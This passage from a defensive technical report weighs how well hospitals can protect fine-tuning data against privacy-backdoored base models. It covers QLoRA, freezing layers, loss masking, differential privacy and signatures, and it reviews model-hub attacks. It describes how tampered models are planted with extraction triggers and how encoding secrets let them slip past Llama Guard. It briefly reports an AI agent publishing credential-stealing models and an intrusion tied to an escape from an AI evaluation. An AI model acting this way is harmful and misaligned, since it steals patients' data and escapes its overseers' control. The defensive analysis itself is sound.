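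How much leakage an attack detects also depends on how it scores records. The basic attack by Liu and colleagues, which uses no second model for comparison, reached an AUC of only 0.553 on the emails with small adapters, against 0.550 for a clean model. Comparing each record's loss with its loss under a reference model made the difference visible. *LoRA-Leak* likewise strengthens its attacks by combining the fine-tuned model with its public base model. A test that uses only the fine-tuned model's loss can therefore miss most of the leakage.

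### Lower precision

Quantized LoRA (QLoRA), which stores the frozen weights with fewer bits, gave the best result among the less demanding measures that Wen and colleagues tested. With 4-bit weights, which can take only 16 values before scaling, the tampered model's rate fell to 0.049, the same as for a clean model with full training. Its AUC was still 0.704, compared with 0.583 for a clean model trained the same way, so the attack still worked.

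Rounding alone probably doesn't explain this result. When Wen and colleagues trained all the weights and then rounded them to 8 bits, the rate fell only from 0.874 to 0.696. With LoRA on an 8-bit model, the rate was 0.065, a fifth of the rate for ordinary LoRA. The order of rounding and training could matter, as could some other difference in the training settings.

The result also may not carry over to larger models. Rounding the small GPT-Neo to 4 bits after training raised the loss from 3.19 to 3.58, which undid about half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Large models usually tolerate rounding better, and whatever preserves their abilities could also preserve the tampering. Zhang and colleagues found that 8-bit rounding gave no protection on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, though they didn't try 4 bits. Using malicious model code, Li and colleagues at Nanjing University still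 recovered 90.4% of planted secrets from a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with QLoRA. An attacker who expected rounding could also include it while preparing the model, which none of these studies tried.

### Freezing and resetting layers

Freezing most of a network protects a clean model much better than a tampered one. When Liu and colleagues trained only the top layers of GPT-2 on the emails, the attack's AUC was 0.573 for the clean model and 0.966 for the tampered one. When Wen and colleagues trained only the final layer of CLIP on ImageNet instead of the full model, the attack's true-positive rate fell from 0.188 to 0.024 for the clean model and from 0.503 to 0.324 for the tampered one. The tampered model's accuracy also dropped, from 74.8% to 68.2%.

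Training only the biases did better. The tampered GPT-2 exposed 3.9% of the emails at a 1% false positive rate, slightly less than the 4.6% for a clean model. It exposed 6.7% of the PubMed texts, compared with 100% when the victim trained everything, and perplexity rose only from 15.5 to 16.0. On the Penn Treebank, however, half the members were still exposed. The low perplexity is also weak evidence that the model learned from the private data, because the attacker had already trained it on similar text and Liu and colleagues don't report its perplexity before the victim's fine-tuning.

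Li and colleagues froze the last eight blocks of Llama 3.2-3B during LoRA training on medical questions and answers. Their malicious code still recovered 99.8% of the secrets, down from 100% without freezing. The model's task score was 6.1% below that of clean fine-tuning, while ordinary LoRA's was 2.4% below.

Li and colleagues ran a separate experiment that helps explain why freezing those blocks didn't work. They restricted the attack's updates to the last trainable layers and varied how many of those layers it could use.

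| Layers the attack can change | Secrets recovered | Task score (ROUGE-L) |
|---|---|---|
| Output head only | 0% | 0.168 |
| Last 4 | 0.25% | 0.163 |
| Last 8 | 14.35% | 0.162 |
| Last 14 | 99.75% | 0.157 |
| All trainable layers | 100% | 0.151 |

The model has 28 blocks, so freezing eight leaves 20 trainable, which is more than the attack needs. A hospital might stop the attack almost completely by training only the last four blocks. But the medical task could use all the trainable layers in these tests, so the scores don't show how this restriction would affect medical performance. The attack also uses code to create its own training examples, and an attack that relies only on the weights might need more or fewer layers.

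There is even less evidence on resetting layers. A hospital with a clean copy of the model could restore the top layers itself, but the results of Liu and colleagues give little reason to rely on this. Across five ways of training and three datasets, the restored model leaked more than a clean one, as measured by AUC, in 13 of 15 cases and less in the other two, both on PubMed. None of the main attack studies reports replacing layers with random weights as a defence, so how much accuracy this would lose is also unknown.

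### What loss masking leaves untested

Leaving queries out of the loss gave the clearest protection of any cheap measure. To interpret the fall from 29.8 to 5.2, it helps to know how Zhang and colleagues compute the score. If a reply has r tokens, the closest real query has x, and the two agree on the first p tokens, the score is

100 × 2p / (x + r)

The secret instruction supplies the query's first word. If both texts have 20 tokens and share only that word, and it is a single token, the score is already 5. A mean of 5.2 is therefore close to what an attacker could get without recovering any private content.

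This was one test on one model and one dataset, with no clean model trained the same way for comparison. Zhang and colleagues also don't report whether masking changed the model's performance on its task. A question-answering product uses the queries only as input, so any loss in performance may be small, but a hospital would have to measure it.

Most importantly, the test didn't cover replies, which Zhang and colleagues leave to future work. A publisher could train the base model to repeat earlier replies in response to a secret instruction, just as it did with queries. Masking wouldn't prevent this, because the replies still count towards the loss. Replies may even be easier to extract than queries, since a chat service normally returns them.

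### Training length, weight decay and duplicates

Longer training strengthens Zhang and colleagues' attack instead of overwriting it. In their ten-epoch run with Qwen2.5-7B, the mean match reached 31.4 after four epochs and 51.2 after six, then levelled off near 60. Wen and colleagues found that their attack still worked after 20,000 training steps.

The number of epochs alone doesn't determine leakage. The ten-epoch run had a match of 44.2 after its fifth epoch, while the main experiment, which stopped after five, reached 29.8. Training software often lowers the learning rate gradually towards the planned end, so a longer run may make larger changes in its early epochs. A hospital therefore can't safely reuse an epoch limit from one training schedule with another.

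In untampered models, *SOFT* likewise found that leakage grew with the number of epochs, and also with model size.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step to discourage overfitting, didn't cancel the effect of tampering. Liu and colleagues applied it at an unusually high setting while training GPT-2 with LoRA on the emails. At a 10% false-positive rate, the attacker identified 85.6% of members with the tampered model and 38.3% with a clean one.

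Removing duplicates lowered leakage on the Penn Treebank, but even after Liu and colleagues removed every repeated passage of ten tokens or more, the tampered model leaked more than a clean model trained on the original data. The result also depends on which version of a record the attacker has. When the attacker tested the shortened records the model was trained on, heavier deduplication made membership inference easier. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the smaller dataset, in which each record stands out more.

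### Restricting what the service returns

Restricting outputs does not affect the model's training. When Wen and colleagues let the attacker see only the five most probable tokens at each step, the attack's true-positive rate fell from 0.874 to 0.448, still 16 times the clean model's 0.028. They also note that an attacker may be able to recover the hidden probabilities if the service lets users raise or lower the probability of chosen tokens. The hospital should therefore turn that feature off.

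Returning only text would block this attack, but not the one by Zhang and colleagues. They added 1,000 examples of refusals to harmful requests to the training data, as a developer might do before releasing a chatbot. Llama 3.1-8B then refused 11.9% of extraction attempts, up from 1.8%. But when the attacker requested 30 replies instead of 10 and discarded the refusals, the mean match was 44.9, slightly above the original 43.3.

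A filter on replies can also fail if the attacker controls the format of the replies. Li and colleagues tested Llama Guard, Meta's model for detecting unsafe content, on extracted secrets. It let through 23% of replies that contained the secret in plain text, but 94% after the malicious code had encoded the secrets to look like system identifiers. Limits on the number of queries are more promising against attacks that need hundreds of thousands of replies. Li and colleagues' attack would need only about 880 queries for 850 secrets, so a limit would have to be much stricter to stop it.

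### Differential privacy against the same attacks

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a tampered Llama 3.1-8B with DP-SGD on 5,000 mathematics problems, then tested it on 500 others.

| Epsilon | Test problems solved | Mean match | Best match in ten replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 14.0% | 50.9 | 83.0 |
| 4 | 1.2% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| 8 | 2.2% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 1.8% | 1.1 | 3.5 |
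| 50 | 3.6% | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 1.3 | 4.2 |

Differential privacy practically stopped extraction at every setting, but the model also solved far fewer math problems. It solved 70 without differential privacy, 23 at epsilon 100 and six at epsilon 4. Training with differential privacy also took about 1.5 times as much memory and time.

Li and colleagues, whose attack recovered nothing at epsilon 4, report a similar trade-off. On tasks where the model's ability depends on fine-tuning, more than half of the improvement disappeared. They give no further settings or scores for this test.

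In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the tradeoff depended heavily on the base model. They trained small adapters for GPT-2 on the Penn Treebank.

| Epsilon | AUC, clean | AUC, tampered | Perplexity, clean | Perplexity, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No differential privacy | 0.701 | 0.998 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| 0.05 | 0.520 | 0.535 | 73.6 | 27.6 |
| 1 | 0.521 | 0.548 | 68.6 | 25.9 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.546 | 66.6 | 25.5 |

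At epsilon 1, the attack on the tampered model did little better than guessing, and the model still predicted text better than a clean model trained without differential privacy. The attacker had already trained the tampered model on similar text, so it had less to learn from the private records. A medical model from an honest publisher would have the same advantage. The hospital could also train a general model on public clinical text first, then use differential privacy only when training on its own notes.

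Even so, the models trained with differential privacy lost much of the benefit of the private data. At epsilon 0.05 a model can learn almost nothing from individual records, so the perplexity at that setting, 27.6, is a reasonable estimate of the tampered model's perplexity before fine-tuning. On that assumption, training at epsilon 1 achieved about 38% of ordinary training's improvement, and training at epsilon 2 about 48%. Li and colleagues report a similar loss of benefit.

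Wei gives figures for NeuroImprint when participants add the noise themselves. At epsilon 1, the server recovers 3.2% of records and accuracy falls from 92.1% to 78.4%. At epsilon 8, it recovers 31.7% and accuracy is 91.8%. Most of Wei's other large-scale figures are projections, so these numbers are weak evidence of how much data leaks or how much accuracy the noise takes away.

### Whether these trials were well tuned

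The collapse in the mathematics test probably overstates what differential privacy has to cost. With a batch size of B and d trainable weights, the noise that DP-SGD adds to the average gradient has a typical length of

σC√d / B

while the average gradient itself can't be longer than C. Zhang and colleagues report a batch size of 48 for all their supervised fine-tuning. If they trained all 8 billion weights, even a σ of 0.5 would make the noise more than 900 times as long as the longest possible gradient. Training can survive a high ratio, because most of the noise points in directions that barely affect the output, but 48 is a poor choice. A batch of 1,000 would divide the noise by about 21 for the same σ. Each record would then take part in more of the steps, so σ would have to rise too, though by much less.

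*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) states that private fine-tuning generally needs large datasets and very large batches to be useful. Its other settings for private training also differ from those for ordinary training. For example, the scale of the LoRA correction is 512 instead of 32, which strengthens the effect of the trained matrices without adding noise to the gradients. Zhang and colleagues describe no such adjustments. Liu and colleagues' Treebank dataset, with only about 350 records, was far too small for a fair test.

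The results at large epsilons also suggest a problem with the settings. An epsilon of 100 permits probabilities to differ by a factor of about 10⁴³, which is no real guarantee, yet the model still lost two thirds of its accuracy. By a rough calculation for batches of 48, raising epsilon from 4 to 100 only halves the noise, so training would remain difficult across that range. Low leakage in such a run may mean that the model learned very little.

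Two baselines are also missing. Zhang and colleagues don't report the model's mathematics score before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether private training improved or damaged the model. They also don't provide a reliable clean model for comparison. Their separate table of extraction results on these mathematics problems repeats their results on financial questions digit for digit. It lists a mean match of 37.6 for the tampered Llama model, compared with 50.9 in the differential privacy test.

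More recent methods reduce the performance lost to differential privacy. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a controller to allocate the privacy budget during fine-tuning. In more than 1,600 experiments on models up to Mistral-7B, it improved task performance by an average of 5.6% over other private methods at the same epsilon and delta. It reached their final performance with 13% to 43% of the training updates. Dong (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, first generates synthetic records with differential privacy and uses them to choose what to fine-tune, so repeated selection doesn't use more of the privacy budget. This method also outperforms earlier private methods.

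Both papers compare their results mainly with other private training methods, and Dong still describes the gap to ordinary fine-tuning as substantial. The evidence therefore indicates that differential privacy lowers performance, but by less than the mathematics test suggests.

### A comparison at equal performance

No experiment has yet compared all these measures on the same models and records. Researchers could take a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, prepare one tampered version for each main attack, and fine-tune these and a clean version on tens of thousands of de-identified clinical notes. Each measure would get the same number of tuning runs, and those for differential privacy should use public notes.

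The main result would be a curve of leakage against diagnostic accuracy for each measure. The control would be ordinary training stopped early. If it leaked as little as DP-SGD at the same accuracy, DP-SGD's measured benefit would come mostly from the model learning less. A run with clipping but no noise would show how much poor settings had reduced accuracy.

The attackers would know which measure the victim used and could prepare their models for it. They would try to extract replies as well as queries, and would test membership with a reference model. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes sensitive from non-sensitive data when measuring privacy and utility. The same distinction would be useful here, because reproducing a stock phrase from a clinical note does much less harm than reproducing a patient's name.

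If LoRA with masked queries matched well-tuned differential privacy on these curves, a hospital could reasonably choose it to defend against the attacks in the experiment, but would have no guaranteed limit on what a new attack could extract. If leakage rose sharply once the attackers prepared for LoRA or masking, differential privacy would be worth a considerable loss of accuracy for records as sensitive as clinical notes.

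## How much trust in the publisher remains

If a hospital could be sure that its model's publisher was honest and secure, it would only have to limit the ordinary leakage of training data from a model nobody had tampered with, and could give up less accuracy to do so. A well-known company has strong reasons not to tamper with its models, but a hospital has few ways to check whether the company has done so.

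### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature shows who signed a model and that nobody has changed the files since, but not whether the signer trained it honestly on secure systems.

An insider could plant a backdoor that the company then signs in good faith. The attack by Zhang and colleagues needs only extra training examples, so an employee who can add to the training data could carry it out without touching the weights or the signing key. Sigstore's public log helps a company notice if a rogue insider signs a model in its name, but it wouldn't help here because the company itself would have approved the release.

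The signature also covers only the last step in a model's history. According to Google, one team usually trains a large general model, another fine-tunes it for a task, and a third builds it into a product, and these teams may belong to different companies. If a university lab downloaded a counterfeit of a general model, trained it further on medical text and signed the result, the lab's signature would still be valid. Google recommends verifying a model whenever someone trains it further, but the hospital can't tell from the finished files whether the lab did so.

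### Why a known name might be enough

A publisher that steals data risks its business. Let G be what it gains from the theft, L what it loses if someone exposes it, and q the chance of exposure. The theft pays only if

G > qL

If the stolen records are worth $1 million and the publisher's reputation is worth $10 billion, theft pays only when the chance of exposure is below one in 10,000. Stealing from 1,000 customers would raise the break-even chance of exposure to one in ten, but each additional victim might notice the theft.

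Signatures strengthen this argument because a signed file is lasting evidence of who released it. Thousands of users may keep copies, and if someone invents a better detector in five years, it will work on those copies too. The publisher will then find it hard to deny releasing the file.

The known attacks on model hubs also fit this view. In nearly all of them, strangers exploit someone else's name, which is much easier than building a trusted company and then betraying its users.

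### Attacks on model hubs

The counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter shows how easily an attacker can fake popularity. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two patterns typical of automatic sign-ups. Some of these accounts also followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly identical malicious code two weeks earlier. The names of those repositories imitated current models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

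In November 2026, an AI agent published credential-stealing models on Hugging Face and exposed its own credentials first. According to ThreatRoundup, the malicious program in a fake Llama model ran on the agent's machine 14 seconds after the upload. Five hours later, the same account published another model under a new name, and Hugging Face showed no warning. The site disabled all 13 repositories that day. JFrog, the security firm that discovered the campaign, found no sign of a real victim.

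An attacker can also take over an account name that a publisher has given up. Saraf and Balassiano (2025) explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* that software usually requests a Hugging Face model by its publisher's account name and the model's name. After a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the same account name and upload a different model at the old address.

Users may notice nothing if the original publisher moved its models to a new account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so existing software keeps working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same software downloads the attacker's model.

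Saraf and Balassiano, who work for the security firm Palo Alto Networks, tested this on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry both offered models whose publishers had deleted their Hugging Face accounts. For each platform, they registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model containing code that let them run commands remotely. Deploying the models gave them access to the machines running them. On Google's platform, this was a container with limited permissions. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for abandoned models and blocking their deployment.

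A hospital that pins an exact version would get an error instead of the attacker's files, because the attacker's repository wouldn't contain that version. Checking for the original publisher's signature would also expose the switch.

Impersonation can also expose a hospital's own model when staff upload it. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered an account in a company's name. Employees assumed the account was official, joined it and uploaded private models. As the account's owner, the researcher could read and change them. Hospital staff who made this mistake with a fine-tuned model would give an attacker white-box access, even if the hospital had planned to offer only an API.

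The hub can also be compromised. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's processing machines. The intruder then collected credentials and spread to several internal systems over a weekend. Elastic, a security software company, links the intrusion to an escape from one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations. It reports that the only customer content the intruder accessed was solutions to evaluation tasks in five datasets. Neither company reports any tampering with public models, but an intruder with this much access might have been able to attempt it. Signatures made outside the hub would protect users against such tampering.

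*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) mentions NVIDIA's purchase of Hugging Face, which puts a major model publisher in control of the hub. A hospital that downloads an NVIDIA model there and relies on the site to check the model's signature is trusting NVIDIA for both the model and the check. The hospital can avoid this by verifying the signature itself.

Stokel-Walker also reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safety restrictions removed. Altered copies of well-known models are therefore common there, so changed weights from an unfamiliar uploader aren't suspicious in themselves.

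### Whether anyone has used a privacy backdoor

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a privacy backdoor in a released model, apart from those that researchers built for experiments. This is only weak evidence that no others exist.

Tampered weights don't run code or send data anywhere, as password-stealing programs have to, so they lack the two signs security firms look for. The attacker collects the data later through queries that may look like normal use, and a membership test could be a single query containing one patient's note. If the records turned up elsewhere, the hospital would probably suspect an ordinary break-in first. The main backdoor scanners also haven't been tested on privacy backdoors.

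Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that at least one such model is in circulation, and a 10% chance that anyone would have discovered and reported it by now. The absence of reports should lower the 20% only to

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

A better reason to think these attacks are rare is that criminals have easier options. A malicious script can steal passwords within seconds, while an attacker who uses a privacy backdoor has to wait for someone to fine-tune the model on valuable records, then find the fine-tuned model and get access to it. That effort makes more sense for an attacker who wants a particular organization's data.

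### Why a known name might not be enough

The argument from reputation depends on a reasonable chance that tampering will be exposed, and Zhang and colleagues show that benchmark scores don't provide one. They tested clean and tampered models on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The table gives percentages for the version of their attack that uses ordinary supervised training.

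| Model | AlpacaEval 2, clean | AlpacaEval 2, tampered | MMLU, clean | MMLU, tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.0 | 33.0 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.1 | 47.2 | 79.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 7.4 | 9.4 | 52.7 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 18.7 | 24.4 | 60.4 | 61.4 |

The largest drop was 0.6 points, and all four tampered models did better on AlpacaEval 2. A hospital comparing models by their scores might prefer the tampered ones.

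Exposing a publisher also requires showing that it acted deliberately. That would be easy if a model repeated its training queries in response to a strange instruction, but much harder with the head start that Liu and colleagues gave their models, since honest training on medical text has a similar effect.

Reputation also matters less to some of the parties involved. A disgruntled employee or an intruder in the training systems doesn't bear the company's losses, and a government could order a publisher to cooperate. A small publisher has less to lose. If its reputation is worth only $1 million, stealing records worth slightly more would be profitable even if exposure were certain.

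The last point matters because the hospital may want a medical edition of a general model, and a small company or research group may be the only one offering it. Such a publisher has enough resources for the attack, since Zhang and colleagues started from existing Qwen and Llama models and used only 5,000 ordinary training examples, plus the examples that planted the backdoor.

A major publisher's reputation is a good reason to think the publisher itself is unlikely to tamper with a model, but it gives little assurance against tampering by insiders or intruders. An unknown publisher's reputation offers almost no protection.

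### Ways to need less trust

Besides signing a model, a publisher could sign a record of how it made the model. The record would contain hashes of the starting model, the training data, the code and the finished weights, so investigators could later check whether a given dataset was the one the publisher used. Google and Sigstore describe signed datasets and tamper-proof records as future goals. A signed record could still be false if the publisher lied or an intruder controlled the system that produced it. Even an accurate record wouldn't rule out tampering, because the listed data could include backdoor examples.

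Publishing the data and code would let others look for such examples. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both for its OLMo models, as does the research group EleutherAI for Pythia. In the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the same instruction appears in thousands of training examples with only the opening word changed, so a search for repeated text should find it. An attacker could make the search harder by varying the wording.

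A dishonest publisher could leave the backdoor examples out of the published data, but retraining the model from that data would produce a version without the backdoor. The retrained weights wouldn't match the published ones exactly even if the publisher were honest, because computers round numbers slightly differently when they split the work in different ways. A small mismatch therefore doesn't prove the publisher was dishonest. If the hospital uses the retrained version, it doesn't need to interpret the mismatch.

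Retraining everything is expensive, but the hospital could repeat only the last stage of the medical edition's training. It could take a general model from a major publisher and train it on public clinical text. It would then no longer have to trust the medical edition's publisher, though it would still depend on the general model.

An independent auditor could examine data and training logs that a publisher won't release publicly. The auditor should sign the hashes of the files it examined, so the hospital can confirm it has the same version. The hospital would still depend on the auditor's honesty and skill, and an audit that only tested the finished model could miss tampering designed to pass those tests.

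Training a model from scratch removes the publisher altogether. A common rule of thumb puts the number of calculations at

6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model like Llama 3.1-8B, with 8 billion parameters and about 15 trillion tokens, takes about 7.2 × 10²³ calculations. A chip that managed 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second would need about 57 years, so the hospital would have to rent hundreds of chips for weeks or months. A model the size of BERT, with 110 million parameters, would need about two days on one chip to train on 100 billion tokens. That might be enough for sorting notes into categories, but not for writing good clinical text. The hospital would still rely on training text and software from other people.

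### Who answers for a leak

The hospital would probably have to answer for a leak, even if a publisher caused it. European data protection law makes the organization that decides how and why to use personal data responsible for securing it. That organization must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA covers hospitals and the contractors that handle patient data for them. A publisher that only posts a model for download wouldn't normally count as one of those contractors.

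A hospital may also struggle to recover its losses. Many open models, including Qwen2.5-7B, use the Apache 2.0 licence, which offers the files without warranty. The licence also excludes most liability, except where the law imposes it for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. The hospital would have to prove such an act, and a signed copy of the tampered file would help.

Regulators have examined companies over their training data in at least two cases, neither of which involved a tampered base model. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 finding by South Korea's privacy regulator that the chatbot company ScatterLab had used private conversations containing names, phone numbers and addresses. In 2026, Canadian regulators found sensitive information in conversations that OpenAI had used for fine-tuning, despite filtering and human review.

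Official guidance supports several of the measures a hospital might take. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries issued joint advice on AI data security. It recommends digital signatures and records of where data came from, and lists differential privacy among the ways to protect sensitive data. It mainly addresses unreliable or tampered training data, rather than base models designed to leak fine-tuning data.

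The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, directly or through queries, is insignificant. A hospital that publishes weights from which someone can recover patients' notes may therefore be publishing personal data.

### What the hospital should do

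The hospital's options depend on who might have tampered with the model (a copycat, a hijacker or the publisher itself) and on how the hospital plans to release its own version. Once tampered weights get past the first checks, most of the other safeguards are equally effective against all three attackers.

| Safeguard | Attackers it works against | If the hospital offers an API that returns text | If the hospital publishes the weights |
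|---|---|---|---|
| Signature from an expected identity | Copycats, and hijackers who can't sign as the publisher | Keeps out altered files | The same |
| Standard library code only | All three, if they rely on malicious code | Prevents code-based theft | The same |
| Inspection and a trial run | All three, unless they designed the tampering to pass | Catches some known attacks | The same |
| New LoRA adapter on the attention layers only | All three | Does little against trained recall of queries | Should block the published data traps, but this is untested |
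| Leaving queries out of the loss | All three | Stopped query extraction in one test | Doesn't stop data traps |
| Limits on queries | All three | Slow down bulk extraction | No protection |
| Removing identifiers | All three | Protects whatever the hospital removes | The same |
| Differential privacy with a small epsilon | All three | Limits what the model reveals about each record | The same limit, even if the attacker reads every weight |

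A hospital that plans to offer an API to its affiliated clinics could combine these safeguards in the following order. At each step, the hospital still relies on an assumption.

1. Remove identifiers, repeated passages and any fields the model doesn't need. The hospital still assumes that the remaining text won't identify patients.
2. Choose a general model that a major publisher has signed and that runs on standard library code. Verify the signature on the isolated machine, then delete any Python files. The hospital still assumes that the publisher is honest and that nobody has compromised its training systems.
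3. Train this model on public clinical text instead of downloading someone else's medical edition. The hospital still assumes that nobody has tampered with the public text. This step may also make the model memorize private notes more readily, so it works best with differential privacy later.
4. Inspect the weights and do a full-length trial run with invented notes. The hospital still assumes that any tampering would respond to the invented notes as it would to real ones.
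5. Fine-tune on the private notes with differential privacy, protecting each patient as a unit with an epsilon of about 1. Use a new adapter and leave queries out of the loss. The hospital no longer has to assume that the publisher is honest, but it still assumes that the training software works correctly and that notes about one patient reveal little about another.
6. Return only text, restrict access to known clinics and limit the number of queries. Check that any hub account used to store the model really belongs to the hospital. The hospital still assumes that nobody will steal the weights or a clinic's login.

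If differential privacy makes the model too inaccurate to be useful, the hospital could raise epsilon or leave out differential privacy. It would then have to trust the publisher much more, and rely much more on the other safeguards to catch or weaken any tampering. That may be a reasonable risk if the model comes from a major publisher and only a few known clinics can query it.

The same risk isn't reasonable if the hospital plans to publish the weights. Anyone could then examine the model for as long as they liked, including with attacks invented later, and the hospital couldn't take back the copies. It should publish only a model trained with a small epsilon or without the private notes.
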